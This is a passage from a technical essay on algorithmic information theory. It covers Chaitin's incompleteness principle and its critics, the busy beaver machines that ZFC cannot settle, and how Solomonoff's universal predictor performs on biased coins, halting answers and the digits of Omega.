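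With a fixed machine, if one consistent theory proves everything that another proves, its L is at least as high. But a theory can become stronger without proving a higher complexity for any string, so equal L doesn't imply equal strength.

The critics also challenge the broader claim that truths are unprovable because they contain too much information. ZFC proves "N + 1 = 1 + N" for every whole number N. If N has a million binary digits chosen by coin flips, the sentence almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, far more than the 5,000 or so needed to list ZFC's theorems. A short program can list all these sentences, but picking out one of them requires a description of N. The statement that ZFC is consistent, by contrast, is unprovable in ZFC if it is true, yet a short fixed procedure can write it down from the description of ZFC. Its complexity therefore exceeds that of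 the axioms by at most a small constant, which makes it much simpler than the provable sentence about N.

Chaitin also stated a more careful version of his principle, which does hold, that one cannot both prove a theorem more complex than one's axioms and know that it is more complex. For example, ZFC proves "N + 1 = 1 + N" for the random N, but it cannot prove that N is complex. This version stays close to the original theorem and is not meant to explain unprovability in general.

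### A repair and its limits

Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, try to rescue the broader principle by measuring complexity differently. They replace K(x) with

δ(x) = K(x) − the length of x.

When N gains a bit, the complexity of "N + 1 = 1 + N" rises by about one bit, but the sentence gets two bits longer because N appears twice. These sentences therefore never have a large δ, which fits the impression that they are all equally simple. Calude and Jürgensen prove that for any theory like ZFC, the δ of its theorems never exceeds some fixed number. They also show that changing how sentences are coded as binary strings changes δ by at most a constant. With this measure, it is literally true that a theory's theorems cannot be much more complex than the theory.

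The bound also holds for sentences that are not theorems. As Calude and Jürgensen observe for a weak theory of arithmetic, theorems have low δ because they obey the rules of grammar. But false and unprovable sentences obey the same rules. In a language of 15 symbols, there are 15ⁿ strings of n symbols, and as n grows, grammar excludes a growing share of them, such as all strings with two equals signs in a row. One can therefore specify a grammatical sentence by its length and its place in a list of all grammatical sentences of that length. For long sentences, this takes fewer symbols than writing the sentence out. So δ has an upper limit on all grammatical sentences, and a high δ cannot be what makes some of them unprovable. The repair removes the counterexample "N + 1 = 1 + N" but does not provide the explanation expected from Chaitin's principle.

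Calude and Jürgensen also state that the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to zero as n grows, while the probability that a sentence of length n is true stays positive. This would mean that almost all long truths are unprovable, but the result depends on how one counts sentences. For every sentence S, the sentence "0 = 0 or S" is provable and only a few symbols longer than S. In ordinary notation, the number of sentences grows by a roughly constant factor with each added symbol, so these provable sentences make up a roughly fixed share of the sentences of each length. The probability that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence of length n is provable therefore does not tend to zero.

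### The smallest known machine that ZFC cannot settle

We can also use particular machines to locate the limits of ZFC. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take from a blank tape before it stops. Anyone who knows BB(n) can determine whether any such machine stops by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine that is still running after that will run forever.

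Suppose a machine with n states checks every possible ZFC proof and stops only if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC proved the value of BB(n), it could also prove that this machine does not stop within BB(n) steps, and so that it never stops. ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which a consistent ZFC cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So if ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove this and therefore cannot prove the value of BB(n).

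Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit machine that ZFC cannot prove to run forever, using 7,910 states. It tests a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman instead of checking ZFC proofs directly. Aaronson, in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, notes that the result assumes the consistency of a system stronger than ZFC. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the machine also relies on a result for which Friedman published no proof. Later machines search for contradictions in set theory itself. The record for fewest states fell to 748 before the end of May 2016, then declined slowly until October 2026, when it halved in ten days.

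| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

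The 215-state machine has a formal proof in the proof assistant Rocq, written with the help of Claude. The machine checks proofs in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Using ZF instead of ZFC doesn't change the result, because a theorem by Joseph Shoenfield implies that both prove that exactly the same machines run forever.

Briggs, Deka and colleagues (2025) proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870. Their computer-checked proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops. According to BusyBeaverWiki, all the techniques in this proof could be formalised in ZF. The smallest n for which ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n) is therefore between 6 and 215.

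The true value is probably near the lower end. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is at most 20 for set theory and at most 10 for Peano arithmetic. His *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (2025) suggests that ZFC may already fail at seven, eight or nine states. One reason is that some six-state machines run for an immense time before stopping, which suggests that other small machines may also be hard to analyse. The six-state case is not settled either, though BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that fewer than 1,000 machines remained undecided by August 2026.

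These records also support the critics' point that program length is a poor guide to strength. In February 2026, Matthew House built a 372-state machine that searches for contradictions in Peano arithmetic. Since October, the smallest known machine that Peano arithmetic cannot settle has been the 215-state machine for set theory, which is much stronger. Someone may well adapt the new techniques to Peano arithmetic and make its machine the smaller one, since the known sizes depend on which theory's machine people have worked hardest to shorten.

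### How large is L?

The machines also give a rough idea of how large L is for ZFC. A two-symbol machine with n states has a rule table with 2n entries. Each entry uses one bit for the symbol to write, one bit for the direction to move, and log₂(n + 1) bits for either the next state or an instruction to stop. In this format, the 7,910-state machine takes about 236,500 bits and the 215-state machine takes about 4,200.

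Shen's rough limit of 100,000, from the year before the first of these machines, lies between the two figures. The estimates differ mainly because people have found shorter ways to write a program that searches through proofs, and because the length of a program depends on the reference machine. Neither figure is exactly the bound from Chaitin's proof, because his search program also has to recognise statements about complexity and print the string it finds. It may therefore need more than 4,200 bits, though a reference machine with a more efficient programming language could reduce the total. The 5,000 bits in the proof above are therefore only a plausible order of magnitude for a reasonable machine.

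All these estimates are upper bounds, because they measure how short a search program people can write. A ZFC proof of a lower bound on a string's complexity has to rule out every shorter program. The five-state result does this for very small machines, if we measure complexity in states instead of bits. A machine writes at most one symbol per step, so no five-state machine that stops can print a string of 47,176,871 ones starting from a blank tape. ZFC can therefore prove that this string needs more than five states.

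If ZFC can't settle whether some machine with seven to nine states halts, it fails on a rule table of only about 70 to 96 bits, and L could be closer to a hundred bits than to several thousand. But such a failure wouldn't guarantee an L that low, because ZFC might prove that a machine never prints a particular string without proving that the machine runs forever. For example, it might prove that the machine's output, if any, begins with a 1, which rules out every string that begins with a 0.

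## How well does the universal predictor do on uncomputable data?

Chaitin's theorem limits what a theory can prove, but prediction requires only good probabilities. Defenders of AIXI's hypotheses say that M loses little in an uncomputable world, while critics point out that M gives such a world probability zero. Both claims can be true, and M's performance depends on the data. Over a million tosses of a coin with an uncomputable bias, M's log-loss is barely higher than that of someone who knows the bias. M also predicts a million answers to halting questions almost perfectly, but on the digits of Ω it beats coin flipping by at most a constant number of bits.

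Because of dominance, any predictor that has a short program and does well on the million observations gives an upper limit on M's loss, even if that predictor does badly afterwards.

### A coin with an uncomputable bias

Laplace's rule limits M's extra loss over a million tosses to about 20 bits plus a constant. A similar rule, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, roughly halves the 20 bits. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + ½)/(n + 1), which is one half at the start and 0.75 after a single head. The rule is a mixture over all possible biases, with extra weight near 0 and 1. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, use the known result that on any sequence of n tosses, the rule's total log-loss exceeds that of the best fixed bias by at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits, or about 11 bits for a million tosses. M's loss exceeds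 the rule's by at most the length of a program for the rule.

Suppose the bias is an uncomputable number close to 0.7. Someone who knows it exactly still loses about 881,000 bits over a million tosses, because the outcomes are random. If the program for the rule takes 500 bits, M loses at most 511 bits more. The inequality behind Solomonoff's theorem then limits M's expected total squared error to about 177, so its root-mean-square prediction error is at most about 0.013.

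The extra loss is so small because a million tosses determine the bias only to within about a thousandth, or roughly ten binary digits. M needs only those digits, so it doesn't matter yet whether the later ones follow a computable pattern. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* gives a general formula, in which the extra loss grows as about (d/2) · log₂ n when there are d unknown numbers to estimate. A die has five unknown probabilities, since the sixth follows from the others, so the extra loss over a million rolls is about 50 bits plus a constant.

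If the bias θ is computable, M's extra loss never exceeds the length of a program for θ, however many times the coin is tossed. For a typical uncomputable bias, the extra loss grows without limit, but only by one bit each time the number of tosses quadruples. A bound that grows this slowly can be tighter over a million tosses even when the bias is computable. It is then about 11 bits, while a bias with 40 arbitrary decimal digits takes about 133 bits to write down.

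M's predictions also converge to the true bias in almost all cases. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule is itself a computable law, describing a coin whose bias is first drawn at random. By Solomonoff's theorem, M's predictions for such a coin converge to the rule's with probability one, and the rule's predictions converge to the bias. The biases for which M might fail therefore have total probability zero. Since nearly all biases are uncomputable, M succeeds for nearly all uncomputable biases. This argument doesn't show whether a particular bias, such as Ω, is one of the exceptions.

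In the coin example, no program computes the true law, but a simple program comes very close to it. This is why M's guarantee against computable predictors can be enough even in an uncomputable world.

### A list of halting answers

Suppose the nth observation is 1 if the nth program in a computable list stops, and 0 if it runs forever. The list should contain many programs of each kind, so that always predicting 0 does badly. No program can print the whole sequence, but a program needs only a little extra information to print the first million answers.

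As with Chaitin's counting axiom, a program can print these answers given only n and how many of the first n programs stop. It waits until that many have stopped, then prints a 0 for each of the others. For n = 1,000,000, which has 20 binary digits, a self-delimiting code for n takes 31 bits, 11 for the number of digits and 20 for the digits themselves. The number of programs that stop takes another 20 bits, so the program is 51 bits long plus a fixed number of bits for the instructions. For general n, the total is 2 · log₂ n plus smaller terms and a constant. By dominance, M's total log-loss on these answers is at most the length of this program.

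An even shorter program works, because M also counts programs that print more than the observed data. The program can print the first 2²⁰ (1,048,576) answers instead of exactly a million. It needs 11 bits to encode the exponent 20 and 20 bits to encode the number of programs that stop, so its total length is 31 bits plus the instructions. Doubling the length of the list adds only about one bit.

If the instructions take 1,000 bits, M loses at most 1,031 bits over the million answers, whereas coin flipping loses a million. So M assigns a probability of one half or less to the correct answer at most 1,031 times.

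This does not contradict the unsolvability of the halting problem, because M's success here depends on M itself being uncomputable. M's mixture contains a version of the counting program for every possible count. Versions with too low a count stop waiting too early and print a 0 for some programs that later stop, which conflicts with the data. Versions with too high a count wait forever and print nothing, so they contribute nothing to M. Someone running all the versions on a computer could never be sure that the latest one to print a list was the last, because a higher count might still turn out to be right. M's definition avoids this problem by including every program that ever prints the data, however long it takes.

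For a list of any given length, there is also a computable predictor that gets every answer right, since it can have the correct count built in. Its answers beyond that length are not guaranteed to be correct, and a longer list requires a new count.

### The digits of Ω

Because M dominates coin flipping, its loss on a million digits of Ω is at most a million bits plus a constant. To show that M cannot do much better, we need an upper limit on the probability M assigns to these digits. This limit is closely related to the definition of a random sequence.

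In 1966 Per Martin-Löf defined a sequence as random with respect to a law μ if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out. For a fair coin, one such test checks whether the proportion of heads approaches one half. Levin found an equivalent condition in 1973, which Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, state as follows. For a computable law μ, a sequence is random exactly if there is a constant c such that

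M(x₁…x_n) ≤ c · μ(x₁…x_n) for every n.

Suppose a gambler starts with one pound and bets on each symbol in proportion to M's probabilities, at odds that would be fair if μ were true. After n symbols, the gambler has M/μ pounds. The sequence is random if this amount stays below some limit. *Predictability and Randomness* (2024) expresses Levin's theorem in terms of redundancy: a random sequence has at most a constant more redundancy under any semicomputable measure than under μ.

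If μ is the true law, the probability that the gambler ever reaches c pounds is at most 1/c. The chance that M's total log-loss ever falls more than ten bits below μ's is therefore less than one in a thousand. Dominance also keeps the gambler's money from falling below 2^(−K(μ)) pounds. So on a random sequence, M's total loss stays within a constant of μ's.

Ω is random in this sense with respect to a fair coin. Its first n digits are almost incompressible, with a complexity of at least n − 1,000 using the illustrative constant from Chaitin's argument. Suppose M gained k bits on these digits, meaning that its loss was k bits lower than that of coin flipping. Strings like this must be rare. If we cut each one off as soon as M has gained k bits, none of the resulting strings is the beginning of another, so M's probabilities for them sum to at most one. Their coin-flip probabilities therefore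 sum to at most 2^(−k).

M is lower semicomputable, so a program can list these strings as it finds them. Because the strings are so rare, the program can assign each string of n digits a code of about n − k bits. The complexity of such a string is therefore at most about n − k, plus the bits needed to state k and the decoding instructions. For Ω, k can exceed 1,000 only by roughly the length of those extra parts, so M must lose nearly a million bits over a million digits.

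M's forecast that digit a will follow the digits x is the ratio M(xa)/M(x), and on Ω these forecasts have nearly the same total log-loss as coin flips. People in online discussions of Solomonoff induction sometimes claim that M can predict Ω, reasoning that M is as powerful as a halting oracle and that a halting oracle can compute Ω's digits. Someone with a device for computing M could work out Ω, but they would have to use M's values to discover which programs eventually print something, which is a different calculation from forecasting the next digit.

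### Why Ω is so much harder to predict

The complete list of halting answers and the digits of Ω carry the same information, because anyone who had either sequence could compute the other. Ω's digits settle halting questions. Conversely, whether Ω is greater than a given fraction q is a halting question, because one can write a program that adds up the halting probability and stops once the total passes q. The predictor does much better on the list of answers because the list is extremely repetitive, while Ω has almost no redundancy.

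A program for U can express any of the first million halting questions in 31 bits plus a constant, using the question's number and some fixed instructions. So the first 31 bits of Ω, plus a constant number of further bits, settle all million questions, which is why M needs so few bits to predict the answers.

Finding the digits of Ω from the list of halting answers takes far longer. A million halting questions are enough to find a million digits, since each answer halves the range of possible values. But these questions involve fractions with up to a million binary digits. If the list orders programs by length, the programs that contain such fractions appear at around position 2^1,000,000. A million digits of Ω are like a million answers from across this list, selected so that the earlier ones hardly help to predict the later ones.

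The table shows how quickly the losses grow, in bits, with constants omitted. The figures for the coin and the halting answers are upper bounds, while those for Ω are accurate to within a constant.

| Observations | Coin: loss beyond that of someone who knows the bias | Halting answers: total loss | Digits of Ω: total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 19 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | 31 | 1,000,000 |
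| 1,000,000,000 | 16 | 41 | 1,000,000,000 |

### What it means for M to learn

M learns the halting answers in the sense that its average loss per answer tends to zero. With 1,000 bits of instructions, the average loss over the first million answers is at most about 0.001 bits. Its total loss still grows without limit, because M gives the complete infinite list probability zero.

The critics' observation that M gives an uncomputable sequence probability zero is therefore a poor guide to how well M predicts it, which depends on how fast the probability falls as the sequence gets longer. The probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/n for the first n halting answers, ignoring smaller factors, and halves with every digit of Ω.

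If the aliens' box worked through a fixed list of programs, M would soon predict its answers well. With 1,000 bits of instructions, the guarantee starts to improve on coin flipping after about 1,020 answers, or six weeks at one answer an hour. The guarantee doesn't show which answers M will get wrong. M might be almost certain for a long time and then lose many bits on a single program that stops unexpectedly late.

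M is never completely certain, even about simple computable data. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* proves that, whatever the data, M gives the wrong symbol at step n a probability of at least a fixed fraction of 2^(−K(n)). After a long run of 1s, the probability of a 0 is about this large, so it is higher at steps whose numbers have short descriptions. The number 2²⁰ takes about 11 bits to describe, constants aside, while a typical number of similar size takes about 31, so M gives a 0 at step 2²⁰ about a million times the probability it gives a 0 at a typical step nearby. The sum of these probabilities over all steps is finite, so M's total loss on an endless run of 1s can still be finite.

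The predictions can also depend on the choice of universal machine, no matter how much data arrives. Any two versions of M have total log-losses within a constant of each other on every sequence. But Sterkenburg reports that for every pair of versions, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

### Random sequences on which M fails to converge

A predictor's total loss can stay within a constant of the best possible while its individual forecasts remain wrong. Hutter found that this can happen in mixtures over coins when there are gaps between the coins' biases. Suppose a mixture contains only two coins, which give 1 a probability of 1/4 and 3/4 and start with equal weight. On the sequence 010101…, neither coin gains a lasting advantage, so the mixture's probability for a 1 alternates between 1/2 and 3/8 and never settles at 1/4 or 3/4. Yet the mixture's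 total log-loss stays within one bit of each coin's.

M contains far more hypotheses and would quickly learn this particular sequence. But Hutter and Muchnik showed that a similar failure can occur even when the source is a fair coin. By Solomonoff's theorem, M's predictions then converge to one half with probability one, but they constructed a universal prior and a random sequence on which convergence fails. They also found errors in two published proofs that the predictions converge on every random sequence. One might expect such convergence because Levin's condition defines randomness through M itself.

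Their sequence, α, is built one digit at a time. The nth digit is 0 if adding a 0 gives a string whose probability under M is at most 2^(−n), its probability under coin flipping, and 1 otherwise. M's probability for the first n digits of α therefore never exceeds 2^(−n), which makes α random by Levin's condition. As estimates of M rise, some 0s in the estimate of α change to 1s, so a program can approach α from below if we read α as a binary fraction.

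Hutter and Muchnik then define a predictor ν that treats the data as the digits of a number drawn at random from those below α. If the digits so far agree with α and α's next digit is 0, ν predicts 0 with certainty, because a 1 would make the number larger than α. If they agree and α's next digit is 1, ν gives 1 a probability below one half. Since a program can approach α from below, ν is lower semicomputable.

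A mixture with weight 8/9 on ν and 1/9 on M is still universal, because it is always at least one ninth of M. Whenever the next two digits of α are 01, this mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, whereas a fair coin would give it one half. In a random sequence, this happens at about a quarter of all positions, so the predictions never converge to one half.

Antonín Kučera and Theodore Slaman proved that every random number that a program can approach from below is the halting probability of some universal machine. α is therefore a version of Ω, and a suitably chosen universal prior predicts many of its digits better than chance. But this doesn't support the claim that M can predict Ω. Over a million digits, the mixture gains at least about 100,000 bits at the positions just described, but loses almost all of this gain at other positions. Levin's condition limits its overall gain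 to a constant, as it does for every universal prior.

Lattimore and Hutter extended the result to all universal priors that are mixtures over the lower semicomputable semimeasures. For each such prior, there is a random sequence of fair coin flips on which the predictions don't converge to one half. They left open whether any other universal prior avoids the problem. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) generalises Hutter and Muchnik's argument from the fair coin to other computable sources that satisfy a boundedness condition.

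Tossing a fair coin produces such a failure with probability zero. Lattimore and Hutter also cite a result by Kenshi Miyabe that M converges on every sequence that passes all randomness tests, including those that use a halting oracle. The exceptions, like α, pass every test that an ordinary program can run but fail one that uses a halting oracle. In a world with uncomputable devices, one of them could output such a sequence.

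A predictor other than M can avoid the failures. Hutter and Muchnik construct a lower semicomputable predictor that converges on every random sequence from every computable source, but it doesn't dominate all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Lattimore and Hutter note that the predictor's rate of convergence is unknown. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) proposes another method, whose sum of squared errors is finite on every random sequence and has a finite expected value, as in Solomonoff's theorem.

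## Can the agent use an uncomputable signal to predict other things?

M predicts the digits of Ω hardly better than chance, but an agent that has already seen some of the digits might use them to predict something else. Participants in an online discussion of Solomonoff's method disagreed about whether M would learn to do this.

The discussion began with a story about an orb in the solar system that emits the digits of Ω. Bob, a human, calculates the first two digits, finds that they match the orb's, and concludes that the orb is emitting Ω. He can't predict its later digits, so he has no advantage at that task over Alice, who predicts with M. But he can write a program that searches for a proof of some theorem and use the orb's digits to find out whether the search will succeed. This lets him correctly predict which theorems mathematicians will prove. Alice replies that she can do the same,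 because some of her hypotheses use the orb's digits the way Bob does.

One participant objected that M would treat these successes as coincidences, because no program can produce the digits and M would therefore have no basis for predicting that later digits would be as useful as earlier ones. The story's author answered that a program can give each new digit a probability of one half and still use the digits it has seen to predict other things. If this program is 500 bits longer than one that ignores the orb and gives every outcome a probability of one half, about 500 successes predicted with near certainty offset the extra length.

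The objector also doubted that theorems were a good example. M's hypotheses have unlimited time, so if mathematicians eventually prove or refute a sentence, a program can find the proof or refutation by searching, without the orb. The digits add information only about questions that no search settles, such as whether certain programs run forever. The agent can check its predictions about those questions only if a second uncomputable source supplies the answers.

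The participants agreed that two orbs make a simpler example. The orbs take turns, and the second repeats each digit of the first. If the first emits 1, 0, 0, the agent observes 110000. No program can print the whole sequence, but a very short one can predict every second digit by copying the digit before it.

### Why a limit on total loss is not enough

The story relies on M's log-loss guarantee against computable predictors. One such predictor, the copier, assigns probability one half to each digit of the first orb and probability 1 to the second orb showing the same digit. Over a million pairs, the copier loses a million bits, all of them on the first orb. If its program is 100 bits long, M loses at most 1,000,100 bits in total. But M could lose 990,000 bits on the first orb and 10,100 on the second without exceeding this limit.

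This could happen if some hypotheses predict the first orb's digits correctly by chance. A hypothesis that assigned probability 1 to each of ten digits, and was right every time, gains a factor of 1,024 over the copier. It may then predict that the second orb's next digit will differ from the first's. That digit refutes it, but until then it lowers M's confidence that the second orb will match the first. If new hypotheses of this kind kept appearing, M might never become confident about the second orb. Hutter posed the question in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), remarking that any child would soon notice the repetition and predict the copies perfectly.

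### Normalised M learns computable patterns

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that normalised M learns the repetition and every other computable pattern. Let f be a program that reads the data so far and outputs 0, 1 or "no prediction". If f always finishes, and on a particular sequence it makes infinitely many predictions and is right every time, then the probability that normalised M gives to the correct symbol tends to 1 at the positions where f predicts. This holds whatever the other symbols in the sequence are.

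The proof compares the correct next symbol, b, with the wrong one, b′, after data x. We have to show that M(xb′)/M(xb) tends to 0. We can run all the programs behind M and stop each one as soon as its output contradicts f. Every program that would have gone on from xb′ now prints exactly xb′ and stops, because f is right throughout x and xb′ contains the first contradiction. M(xb′) is therefore at most a constant times 2^(−K(xb′)), which is, up to a constant factor, the chance that a machine fed with coin flips prints exactly xb′ and stops. Changing the last symbol of a string changes its complexity by at most a constant, so

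M_norm(b′ | x) ≤ c · 2^(−K(xb)) / M(xb) for some constant c.

The numerator counts programs that output exactly xb and then stop, and the denominator counts all programs whose output begins with xb. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky showed in 2010 that this ratio tends to 0 along every infinite sequence, but they did not publish the proof. Andreev and Kumok (2014), in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x*, report the result from a copy that Miller gave them. They also point out that the ratio does not shrink for the strings 01, 001, 0001 and so on, which are not all beginnings of the same sequence.

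The learning theorem no longer depends on that unpublished proof, at least for patterns that a program can always check. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) proves it for these patterns by a different method.

When both orbs emit Ω, the copier gives the first n pairs a probability of 2^(−n), so M gives them at least a fixed fraction of that. By the inequality above, the probability that normalised M gives to a wrong nth copy is at most a constant times 2^(n − K(Ω₁…Ω_n)). Andreev and Kumok cite a lemma by Miller and Yu which implies that these terms have a finite sum for every random sequence of fair coin flips, including Ω. Normalised M's total error on the second orb is therefore finite over the whole endless sequence.

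### Programs that finish only if the digits are true

Using Ω to answer halting questions is harder than copying, because the program has to wait until its running total reaches the number the digits represent. For the toy machine whose halting probability is 0.625, the program finishes if it is given the true digits 101, but with the false digits 110 it waits for a total of 0.75 and never finishes. A time limit would not help, because no program can compute an upper bound on the wait for the true digits of Ω.

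A pattern-finder that uses Ω in this way does not always finish, so the first theorem doesn't apply. But Lattimore and colleagues prove a second version, in which f has to finish only on the beginnings of the actual sequence. The proof now stops a program only after f has finished on every earlier part of the program's output and has predicted a different next symbol. If f gets stuck on some output, that program keeps running, but the proof still works because f can get stuck only on output that already differs from the true data.

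Suppose the orb emits the true digits of Ω, and a second device sometimes reports whether a program halts, always after the orb has emitted enough digits to settle the question. Then f finishes on everything the agent observes, and normalised M's probability for the correct report tends to 1. The orb could also emit a close relative of Ω, the total probability that a universal semimeasure assigns, because *m-sophistication* (2010) shows that a fixed number of extra digits is then enough.

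The second orb could even emit the digits of another universal machine's halting probability, if the first orb stays far enough ahead. M can't do much better than chance on either orb alone, but normalised M learns to predict the second from the first. The calculation for the two identical orbs also applies here, as long as the first orb emits at least one new digit before each digit of the second, so the total error is again finite. The objector was therefore wrong about normalised M's forecasts, which come to rely on future digits as well as past ones.

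The second theorem still requires f to finish even when it makes no prediction. This rules out a program that waits for the nth program on a list to stop and then predicts "halts". Its predictions are always right, but it never finishes if the nth program runs forever. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that normalised M need not learn such patterns, but they leave the question open.

### Plain M can fail to learn to copy

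Without normalisation, M can fail to predict even copied symbols. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which every second symbol copies the one before, but the probability M assigns to the copies does not converge to 1.

The first step is to build a string z that has almost no probability of continuing under M. A program can do this given only a number n. It starts with the empty string and computes rising estimates of M. Whenever the estimate for z0 or z1 exceeds 2^(−n), it extends z with the other symbol and prints that symbol. Each extension abandons a branch with a probability above 2^(−n), so there are fewer than 2^n extensions. After the last one, M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most 2^(−n). But M(z) is at least about 2^(−K(n)), because the program that prints z needs only n. For n = 100, a self-delimiting code takes 15 bits, so M(z) is at least about 2^(−15), ignoring constants,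 while M(z0) and M(z1) add up to at most 2^(−99). The probability under M that no further symbol follows z is therefore close to 1.

Joining such strings, with n growing fast enough that the earlier strings don't matter, gives an endless sequence on which M makes this mistake again and again. The last step is to double every symbol. A program that prints z and nothing more is easy to turn into one that prints the doubled version of z but stops just before the second copy of the last symbol. At infinitely many of these second copies, M therefore assigns at least a fixed share of its probability to the output stopping.

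The failure concerns only that share. M's probability for the wrong symbol still tends to 0, and its probability for the correct copy stays above some fixed positive number, so someone who always guesses the likelier symbol will guess every copy correctly from some point on. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think that the failure occurs for some universal semimeasures but not for all. The theorem also doesn't show that M fails when the repeated digits are those of Ω, because its proof uses a specially built sequence. But it does mean that the positive results cannot simply be transferred to AIXI, whose mixture is not normalised.

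### A halting predictor that needs normalising

An example shows how much normalising can change a forecast. Suppose the nth observation indicates whether the nth program on a list halts. A semimeasure ν assigns "does not halt" a fixed probability ε, say 0.01. It assigns "halts" probability 0 until a simulation of the program stops, and 0.99 from then on. These values never fall, so ν is lower semicomputable.

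| The program | ν: halts | ν: does not halt | Normalised ν: halts | Normalised ν: does not halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops eventually | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| runs forever | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

Normalised ν gives every correct answer a probability of at least 0.99, which no computable predictor can do. On a million programs, half of which halt, normalised ν loses about 7,250 bits. Before normalising, ν loses about 3.3 million bits, far more than coin flipping, because it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01 for each program that runs forever.

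This does not show that normalised M is an almost perfect halting predictor. M's mixture contains ν, but normalising M rescales the whole mixture, not ν separately. After the million observations, ν has lost 2.3 million bits more than coin flipping. Its weight relative to the coin has therefore fallen by a factor of about 2^2,300,000, and it has practically no influence on M's forecasts.

With ε = ½, however, a similar semimeasure can keep its weight. Given the digits of Ω so far, the next digit is 1 exactly if the running total eventually passes a certain fraction, which is a halting question. Let ν give the digit 0 a probability of one half, and the digit 1 a probability of 0 until the total passes that fraction and one half afterwards. On the true digits, ν loses one bit per digit, as coin flipping does. A mixture of ν and M is a universal prior. If M's share is small enough, normalising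 the mixture gives every 0 in Ω a probability near 1 and every 1 a probability of about one half. The normalised mixture then loses only about half a million bits on a million digits.

The limit on predicting Ω does not rule this out, because it applies to lower semicomputable priors and the normalised mixture is not lower semicomputable. But this prior was constructed specifically to get this result, and it still predicts the 1s no better than chance. Other universal priors may gain much less from normalising.

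### How quickly M learns a pattern

Lattimore and colleagues proved convergence without a rate. Bauwens and Kuznetsov rule out the bound they had hoped for, in which normalised M's total error on a pattern is at most proportional to the complexity of f, as it is for a fully computable sequence. For some patterns, there are longer and longer strings on which the total error grows without limit, almost as fast as the logarithm of the length. This happens even in a classification task where the inputs are arbitrary and every label is 0.

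Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove an upper bound on the sum of squared errors, but it is enormous. If a k-bit program can check whether a string fits the pattern, the bound is proportional to k⁴ · 2^(2k). For a 100-bit program, the second factor alone is about 10^60, whereas Solomonoff's bound for a computable sequence with a 100-bit program is about 35. They don't know whether a much smaller bound holds for all patterns. For classification rules that run within a fixed computable time, they reduce it to roughly k³, ignoring logarithmic factors.

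Learning is faster if the predictor doesn't have to predict the signal. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider a version of M that takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. Its total error is at most k · ln 2 plus a constant, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit rule, and it needs no normalising. The proof works with every program that gives the right labels for the inputs that actually occur, so a program that would run forever on false digits of Ω can still be included. AIXI's mixture has the same form, but it takes only the agent's own actions as given. AIXI receives the orb's digits as percepts and has to predict them, so this better guarantee doesn't cover them.

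A predictor with a reflective oracle can also learn to use the orb. Kusum's convergence result covers rules that consult the oracle too, provided they always finish. The rule that uses Ω can meet this condition by asking the oracle what the pattern-finder would print. If the digits are true, the oracle's answers match the pattern-finder's output. If false digits would make the pattern-finder run forever, the oracle answers as if the pattern-finder printed 1 with some fixed probability, so the rule still gives a forecast.

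## Could any finite observer recognise a halting oracle?

The digits of Ω are useful only to someone who has reason to think they are correct, and nobody can calculate more than a few of them to check. Buyers of the aliens' box would have the same problem. AIXI has no hypothesis under which the box is right about every program. But if no amount of testing could distinguish such a box from a less capable device, AIXI may not be missing anything a person could use.

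### Where an uncomputable device might come from

Some well-established theories of physics contain uncomputable quantities. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave can start in a computable state and reach an uncomputable one. *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* derives this from the theorem that a linear process turns every computable input into a computable output if and only if small inputs can produce only proportionately small outputs. Waves in three dimensions break this condition because they can focus, and the height at the focus depends on the wave's initial steepness. Suppose a spherical wave starts at rest with height f(r) at distance r from the centre, and travels one unit of distance per unit of time. At time t, the height at the centre is f(t) + t · f′(t), where f′ is the slope of f.

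We can choose f so that a program can compute its height everywhere but not its slope at r = 1. For every program p that stops, we add a ripple to f that has height 0 and slope 2^(−ℓ(p)) at r = 1. If p runs for s steps, we keep the ripple below 2^(−s) · 2^(−ℓ(p)) everywhere. To compute f to within 2^(−n), we only need to run programs for n steps, because the ripples from programs that stop later add up to less than 2^(−n). But the slopes at r = 1 add up to Ω, so the height at the centre at time 1 is Ω.

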